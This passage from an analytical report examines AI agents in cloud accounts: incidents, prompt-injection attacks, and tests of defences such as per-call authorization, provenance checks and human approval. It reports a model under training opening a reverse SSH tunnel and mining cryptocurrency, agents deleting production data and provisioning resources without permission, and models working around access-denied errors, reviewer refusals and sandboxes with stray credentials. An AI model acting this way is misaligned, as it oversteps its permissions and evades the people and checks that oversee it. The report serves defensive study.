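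The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the logs contained the calls that had started the traffic. In one case, the model had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. Because such a tunnel starts from the inside, it can let an outside machine in past a firewall that filters incoming traffic. The model had also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

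No task prompt included instructions for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks required neither. The team calls this an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining served another goal, but the team does not explain how a tunnel or mined currency would have improved the model's score on a coding task. The team's logs better support the narrower finding that the model issued the calls.

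The team built many of its training tasks from public code but does not say whether anything in that code suggested mining. Planted text in the training material is therefore an untested alternative to the team's explanation. The team also does not report the GPU time lost, the cost or the number of episodes involved.

ROME used computing capacity that its makers had already allocated to it and did not need to rent more. The same section of the report shows how a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) can fall short of its design. The team's system gives each task its own sandbox with limited network access, but the alert came from the firewall outside the sandboxes. In response, the team added training examples in which the model encounters a security trap and takes a safe path. This may reduce the behaviour but does not restrict what the servers can do.

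### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | Permission used | Loss | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An outsider, through a software update | A GitHub token with excessive rights; the prompt was aimed at users' cloud credentials | None reported | A syntax error in the outsider's code |
| METR, March 2026 | An outsider, by prompting an exposed agent | A key for public models, with no spending limit | Free credits worth about $600,000 | Staff questioned the usage |
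| PocketOS, April 2026 | A coding agent | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | Production data until its recovery; emergency work for customers | Offsite copies |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A coding agent | An engineer's role, broader than expected | One service in one region for 13 hours | Not reported; peer review came later |
| Mandiant's client | An accounting agent in a loop | The agent's access to costly APIs | About $50,000, and disrupted transactions | Not reported |
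| DN42, May 2026 | An agent with a scanning task | Full access to an AWS account | $6,531, reduced to $1,894 | The operator saw a card charge |
| ROME, during training | A model under reinforcement learning | GPUs and outgoing network access on training servers | Computing time, amount not published | Firewall alerts and an investigation |

In four of the seven incidents (Amazon Q, PocketOS, Kiro and DN42), someone had issued a credential with far more authority than the work needed. A narrower credential would have prevented or reduced the harm without any change to the model. METR's key already had narrow access, and a spending limit would have helped more.

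ROME is the only case with a published account of an automatic alarm detecting the problem. METR's staff took three weeks to recognise the misuse, and DN42's operator learned of the cost from a card statement. The agents' speed does not fully explain these delays, since METR's loss built up slowly enough that a daily check of spending per key would have caught most of it.

### The search for a case of planted provisioning

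No case made public by early December 2026 appears to establish that planted text led an agent to create resources in a victim's cloud account. Several come close, but each lacks one part. An outsider wrote the Amazon Q prompt to target cloud resources, but it called for deleting them and never ran. The attacker in METR's case did manipulate an agent, but by addressing it directly, and gained a key. METR does not say whether the agent or the attacker added the SSH key to the server. The DN42 agent provisioned resources, but for its owner's task.

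Unauthorised provisioning has also happened without any identified attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), an analysis for the security company Cyera, includes a Claude Code user's report that the agent had created a new Google Cloud project and set up billing for it without permission. It is unclear whether the agent misread its task or followed text from elsewhere.

Attackers plant text for AI agents on the open web, but the best-described campaign sought payments rather than cloud resources. The security company Zscaler found websites that hid instructions from human visitors and told AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. One site posed as the download page for a programming library, a page a coding agent might visit. The fee was worth a few dollars,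 perhaps to stay within an agent's spending limit.

None of the payments to the attacker's wallet matched the amount the site requested, so there is no evidence that the trick worked on a real victim. Zscaler then tried the page on 26 models in a sandbox, and four of them paid. Two of the four, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also the models that most often ran planted commands word for word in Shah's LogJack tests. This overlap suggests that a model's weakness carries over from logs to web pages, though two models are too few to be sure.

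Attackers who want computing power also have simpler methods than deceiving someone's agent. The intruder whom Sysdig observed launched GPU servers with stolen credentials. Others try to use exposed models directly. Help Net Security reports that a day after Symantec's decoy AI service received the attack agent's instructions, it received a request from another address to decode a string, which turned out to be a script for installing mining software. The script seemed to be meant for servers connected to cameras, not for cloud accounts.

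The lack of a public case is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. The provider logs the call under the agent's own identity, so an owner who finds an unexplained server may conclude that the agent made a mistake. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the text the agent read, which the company may not have kept. An owner who identifies the cause often has no legal duty to publish it, particularly if the attack exposed no personal data.

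Many successful attacks could stay hidden. Suppose that owners recognise planted text as the cause in 20% of cases, and that 10% of those cases become public. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming known. After 50 successful attacks, the chance of seeing no public case would be 0.98^50, or about 36%, and after 150 it would be about 5%. The 20% and 10% figures are invented, and with better detection or more open reporting, the lack of public cases would rule out much smaller numbers of attacks. Under these assumptions, a public record this thin could not rule out 50 or 150 attacks, though the calculation does not suggest that they took place.

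### How far to trust the reports

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They judged 344 relevant to companies and counted 188 in which an autonomous system caused harm with no attacker involved. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. Of the 137 incidents they classed as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code. Nearly all the deletions came from coding agents that ran destructive commands with no confirmation step.

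A vendor counted the 188 incidents, and its categories are loose. The three main groups contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218. Overlap could explain the difference, but Halamish and Tokarev do not mention any. Their text lists 19 cases of financial harm, while their chart shows ten. The collection also goes well beyond cloud agents, including robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a customer-service chatbot whose records leaked through a publicly accessible database, an ordinary configuration error.

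Halamish and Tokarev published their summary of PocketOS a month after the data was recovered, but it mentions the deletion of the database and its backups and not the recovery. A tally built from first reports can repeat the worst version of an event. They acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic cases and probably miss harm that leaves no trace. Cyera sells protection for company data, so a high count helps its business.

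Most of the other accounts also come from parties with something at stake. Crane was in a dispute with Railway and had consulted lawyers. Railway was defending a platform it promotes for use with agents, and Amazon was defending its coding tool. METR let several AI companies read its account before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

Statements that damage the speaker deserve more weight than the rest. AWS admitted that its own token had excessive permissions, Railway that its API had no undo, and Amazon that an engineer's role was too broad. METR admitted that it had overlooked three weeks of theft. Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete the volume in one request, which is also credible because they had opposing interests. Explanations of why a model acted as it did are much less certain in all these accounts.

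Publicity also affects which cases are available to study. PocketOS is well known because its founder wrote a post that spread widely, and Kiro because employees spoke to a newspaper. Hardly anyone would write about an agent that launched a forgotten $200 server, and an agent that refused a planted instruction would attract even less notice. Public cases therefore give a distorted picture of typical losses, but they can still show that a particular kind of failure is possible.

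A count of reported incidents cannot give a rate without a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tool calls they make. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December onwards, which they attribute to the greater autonomy that companies were giving coding agents. That may be right, but the number of agents and the public's interest in their failures were also growing. If the number of agents had risen tenfold while reported incidents rose fivefold, reported incidents per agent would have halved.

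Cloud providers could supply some of the missing data on how many calls agents make, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. AWS already marks calls that pass through its own MCP servers, so it could count how many created or deleted resources in a month. Harmful calls would be harder to count, because the account owner would have to work out which calls nobody had wanted.

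## Tests of the defences

Incident reports show that certain failures are possible, but most evidence of how well each precaution works comes from tests. In the log experiments, filters that inspect text before it reaches the model missed nearly everything. Cleaning the telemetry worked, but it protects only telemetry. The remaining defences act on the model, the account's permissions, each tool call, the design of the agent, or the person who approves its actions.

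### Models that resist planted text

Developers train models to ignore instructions in material the models read for a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of that training. In the first, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, planted instructions in outside content. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so this score partly measures how well the model learned to resist a familiar attacker.

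The second test used 1,810 attacks selected from a collection run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models have scored better on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because their models may not have faced the same attacks.

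Newer models are not always harder to manipulate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it changed what those models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Jailbreaking is a different attack from indirect injection, so resistance to indirect injection may not have changed in the same way.

An agent's resistance to attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In *LogJack*, Opus 4.6 ran the planted cloud command word for word in 8.8% of runs, so an operator whose agent reads logs would have been wrong to rely on the perfect coding score.

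Even a low success rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. At 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who planted 1,000 texts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, such success rates describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system.

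Real attackers can also study a defence and adjust. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, tested eight defences, including detectors, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training. The researchers tailored the attack text to each defence and got past each one more than half the time. Their agents ran on two small open models, whose inner workings an attacker can use to optimise the text. Attackers of commercial models usually can't do this. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, also used automated search and human attackers. These attacks broke 12 defences, most of them in over 90% of cases, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A defence's score against fixed attacks is therefore closer to a best case than to an average.

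Better resistance does not make the agent less useful, but it costs money. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented the unauthorised action as a necessary part of the task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60.3%. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98% of trials.

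Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agent that reads 50 million tokens of logs a day would cost $400 a day for input alone. Operators therefore have a reason to give bulk reading to a cheaper model, and bulk reading is where the system takes in text written by strangers.

### Limits on the account

A planted instruction fails if carrying it out requires a permission the model's tools lack, however the attacker words it. Cloud providers' documentation describes several ways to remove or narrow permissions, but not how often each one stops an attack. The evidence that these methods work is mainly that IAM enforces its rules mechanically and that excessive permissions made the damage possible in past incidents.

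The most direct way to limit an agent's permissions is to give each task a separate identity. On AWS, software can take on a role for as little as 15 minutes, with a session policy that can only narrow the role's permissions. An agent debugging one function could receive credentials that only let it read that function's logs. The short lifetime mainly protects against credential theft. It does little against a hijacked agent, which can misuse the credentials within seconds of reading planted text.

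AWS marks calls that agents make through its own MCP servers, so a policy can stop those calls from sharing snapshots, creating users or launching GPU machines without changing the engineer's own permissions. But a coding agent often has a terminal as well. If it runs the same operation there with the engineer's stored credentials, the call has no mark and the policy does not apply.

A model does not always stop when a system blocks it. OpenAI tested how models react to barriers they meet during a task, such as access-denied errors. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the product's other safeguards.

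Credentials left within a model's reach add to the risk. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Removing the stray credentials would have prevented all three models from using them.

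Spending needs its own limits, such as the quotas and bans on expensive machine types already discussed. AWS can also attach a restrictive policy automatically when spending passes a budget, though the budget figures lag by hours. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a budget alone does not cap spending.

Limits on outbound traffic stop an agent from sending data to an arbitrary address. They did not stop Mandiant's testers, who used an approved site, and they have no effect when an agent shares a disk snapshot. AWS lets customers deny calls that touch resources outside their organisation, but this does not block sharing a snapshot, because the snapshot belongs to the customer. Customers need a separate rule to prevent that.

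The main objection to tight permissions is the work of predicting what each task needs. A wrong guess can block a legitimate repair, perhaps during an outage. Many teams write the restrictions into the agent's instructions instead. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of such instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no software control to enforce them.

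### Checks on each call

Per-call authorization is more precise than an account policy because it can consider the task and the argument values. Developers who use common toolkits have to add it themselves. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments, to see whether ordinary code, by default, checks that the specific values in a model's call are allowed before the call runs.

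LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all lacked such a check. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually verifies the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these cannot reliably block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit limits which actions are available and works with a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a design that leaves the check to developers, not as a vulnerability, and did not examine any checks that Stripe's own remote server might add.

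ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built to fill the gap, uses no language model. It applies five rules in order:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: restricted arguments, such as the destination account, must match values that the operator has approved.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the request, which limits repeats.
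5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, including one that causes an error.

In one demonstration, a manipulated model tried to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change in a simulated payment system, but ScopeGate blocked the same call at the second check.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared ways around the rules, such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and malformed amounts, and none worked. The same tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount because it was not greater than the maximum. In another test, a model playing the attacker received the reason for each refusal and had 40 turns to get around the rules. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Nine other requests were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed the remaining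 two, which were legitimate.

There is less evidence on usefulness. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%. The same person designed the control and wrote most of the attacks.

All of these tests involved payments rather than cloud infrastructure. Some of the rules would transfer easily. For a server launch, the operator could approve certain machine types and regions, forbid attached roles and cap the number of machines. A key tied to the task might have stopped the DN42 agent from applying its template repeatedly. Other calls would be much harder to check. AWS's call_aws tool accepts almost any operation. An IAM policy or a Terraform file is a whole document, and a list of approved values can't capture its effect. ScopeGate's ceiling also applies to each call separately, not to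 the total across calls.

The ban on model-written rules also covers rules written in advance, which many companies would find inconvenient. A team that has a coding agent draft its rules would break the separation that the protection depends on.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes permission for each tool call depend on where the call's arguments came from. Its software sits between the agent and its tools and holds the authority that the agent would otherwise have. The agent declares a purpose for each call. If the policy allows the call, the software issues a signed token for that action and resource, often valid for one use within seconds. A second component verifies the token before the tool runs.

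The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in quarantine, must have a high enough trust score, and must have completed any required earlier steps. The tool must be in the catalogue, sensitive arguments must have an acceptable origin, and the policy must permit the declared purpose. Finally, the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with one the agent already holds. For example, if an agent has a token for reading customer records, the engine might refuse it one for sending messages outside.

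The condition on origins protects most directly against planted text. The software blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in a document that the agent read, but allows it if the user also named that recipient. The declared purpose is weaker protection, because the model writes it and an attacker can influence it. The trust score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each suspicious event, to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second event and all its permissions after the third.

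Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which cover everyday tasks such as banking, travel and office work. They wrote the policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded, with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
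|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task, did worse on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap. Progent often failed tasks because its rules did not cover a legitimate tool argument.

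Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o sought only a misleading answer, which involves no tool call for the policy to restrict. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or came through a field that the policy's author had not marked as untrusted. People writing policies are likely to make such omissions often in an account with thousands of operations. AgentCap includes a tool that looks for contradictions in a policy. In the researchers' own customer-service example, it found two rules that together made it impossible to delete a customer.

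The test also included no adaptive attacker and no infrastructure. In an outage, the name of the failing server may appear only in the logs. A strict rule on where data comes from would then block both the correct repair and one planted by an attacker, unless the owner chose to trust that log field.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and users cannot waive it. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database, and records how information flows between them as a graph. The policy specifies which paths through the graph the software should block, allow or ask the user about. For example, it could block any path from a guest's message to the tool that unlocks the front door.

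Ji and colleagues used a smart-home agent of this kind to attack earlier defences. One defence was a model trained to resist injection, but they still got it to open the door by adding a crude override to the owner's request. They report that SEAgent reduced attack success to zero on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on two other benchmarks.

SEAgent's rules work on categories and paths, which makes them better suited to controlling a front door than a cloud account. An operations agent is supposed to read logs and then change servers, so an attack and a legitimate repair follow the same path. The owner has to block both, allow both or ask a person each time. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them, but five of the seven incidents described earlier had no known attacker.

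### Designs that keep untrusted text away from the tools

Another approach is to assume that the model reading the logs may follow instructions in them, and to prevent it from doing anything important. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, published in 2025 by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger consequential actions. It describes six patterns, three of which apply readily to cloud work.

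In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent sets its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. Planted text can still change what goes into a call but cannot add a new one. In the dual-model pattern, a model with no tools reads the outside text, and a second model, which never sees that text, controls the tools. The second model refers to the first's results by labels such as "summary 1", without seeing their contents. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each log entry and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

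These designs make agents less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan cannot choose its next step based on the last log it read, as an engineer investigating a fault would. The best-known test of the approach is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and software runs the program while tracking the origin of every value. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Task success fell further with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model. Ji and colleagues measured drops of up to 34%, and refusals of legitimate actions in up to 20% of cases.

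Long tasks create a further difficulty because agents condense their history when it grows too long. Shah and Kathrotia collect evidence that labels and limits get lost in the process. In one test, the condensed versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, stored memories lost the limits on their source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. As a precaution, the software can mark a whole summary as untrusted if any part of it was, but for an agent that reads logs all day, everything soon becomes untrusted and every change needs an exception.

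Separating the reading model from the acting model also leaves the answer open to manipulation. Even if the reading model can return only one of ten approved repairs, a false diagnosis like those Pasquini and colleagues planted can lead it to return "downgrade the service", and the acting model cannot detect that an attacker influenced the choice.

### Asking a person

By default, most of the cloud products require a person to approve actions. This is the only defence that can use knowledge of what the owner wanted. But in the tests described earlier, people missed most dangerous commands, especially late in a long session. They did better when the screen explained an action's overall consequence.

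A hijacked agent may need several approvals, which gives the person more than one chance to stop it. If an attack took three commands and the person had an independent 13.6% chance of stopping each (the overall rate in Anthropic's test), the chance of stopping at least one would be about 35%. At the 5% rate found after 50 or more prompts, it would be about 14%. A refusal can also come too late, because someone who approves a backup and its sharing with an outside account has already lost the database, even if they then refuse to create a new user.

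The program can also let the model decide when to ask for the user's consent. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a written policy listing when it must pause and ask. In OpenAI's tests on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources, the policy lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A model that does not recognise an action as risky will not stop to ask, so this policy cannot replace a check in software.

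Some companies use a second model instead of a person to review commands. OpenAI's coding tool has such a reviewer. After the reviewer refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A reviewing model does not tire, but it may read the same planted text as the agent. Ji and colleagues cite published attacks that manipulate both the defending model and the model it protects.

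Owners often cannot tell afterwards how well approval worked. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attempt to check recorded agent runs against security rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without those records, a company cannot measure how quickly its engineers approve changes or how often they refuse.

### The planted sentence again

In the earlier example, a sentence in the web server's log tells the reader to send the customer database to an outsider and make sure the outsider can return. The table shows how each defence would work alone, if the owner had set it up correctly and the agent reading the log could create resources and identities.

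| Defence | Effect on the planted sentence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A more resistant model | The model usually ignores it | A reworded sentence on a later attempt |
| No permission to share data outside or create identities | The provider refuses both requests | Data that the agent may read, sent by email or through an approved site |
| Approved argument values, as in ScopeGate | The outsider's account is not on the list, so the call fails | Harmful calls that use only approved values |
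| A check on the origin of arguments, as in AgentCap | The account number appears only in the log, so the call fails | An argument that the policy does not protect |
| Rules on information flow, as in SEAgent | The software blocks the path from log to sharing, or asks the user | Any harm on a path that repairs also need |
| Separate reading and acting models | The model with the tools never sees the sentence | A false finding in an approved form |
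| Approval by a person | The person sees a request to share the database | Approval out of habit, or an account that looks like a partner's |

The first version of the attack is fairly easy to stop, because an operations agent rarely has a reason to share a customer database with a stranger. The attack is harder to stop if the visitor instead plants a false diagnosis that blames the outage on a recent update and recommends an older version with a known flaw. The account permits the change because the agent needs to be able to switch versions. The agent follows its normal path from log to repair, the separate reading model passes the recommendation on, and the engineer sees a familiar fix. A list of approved versions would stop the attack if someone had removed the flawed one. A check on where the recommendation came from would also stop it, but would block an honest diagnosis that relied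 on the same logs.

### What to strengthen first

Model developers tend to start by making the model itself safer. OpenAI calls alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) its "primary lever" against harmful behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Better training helps with every task, including those that need broad permissions and those that no rule anticipated. It also reduces mistakes that no attacker caused. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra still sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval, or gives automated jobs broader permissions than they need.

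Those who favour permissions and per-call checks argue that a control should not depend on the component under attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat every call that a model writes as an untrusted request, so the wording of the planted text does not affect the check. However, people have to write and maintain the policies, which give no protection where they have gaps.

Human approval helps because a person may know that an action has no legitimate purpose, for example because the company has no partner with the account number in the request, or because nobody asked for a new server. Approval catches errors as well as attacks, if the person reads the request. It therefore works best for a few unusual actions, since asking about everything exhausts the reviewer's attention.

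The earlier example allows a rough comparison. It had an expected loss of $5 a month from restarts and $200 from sharing a database. If an eighteenfold improvement in the model carried over to the real system, the total would fall from $205 to about $11. Removing the permission to share would leave $5, and an approval step that stopped 13.6% of both actions would leave about $177. All three results depend on invented starting figures, and the $11 figure also assumes that the attacker does not adapt. Removing the permission would leave $5 even if the attacker adapted, but it is possible only where the task does not need the permission.

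### Official guidance

Official advice leans towards limiting what a manipulated agent can do. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection slips commands into a database query, and developers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate. Language models don't separate the two internally, so the centre warned that prompt injection may never have a similarly complete fix. It advised developers to use ordinary software to constrain the system's actions, and not to give powerful tools to a model that processes text from outsiders.

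OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It attributes this risk to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its separate list for agents, released in December 2025, ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privilege. Both lists are based on expert judgement rather than measured rates of harm.

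In 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Railway's delayed deletion is consistent with that advice, but it came only after an agent had deleted a customer's database.

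Commercial cloud agents follow this guidance to differing degrees. AWS's DevOps Agent tightly limits each approved change, but it both reads the logs and proposes the repair. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent also does both, and by default its incident response plans run without approval. To follow the British advice strictly, an administrator would have to give one agent access to the logs and another the power to make changes.
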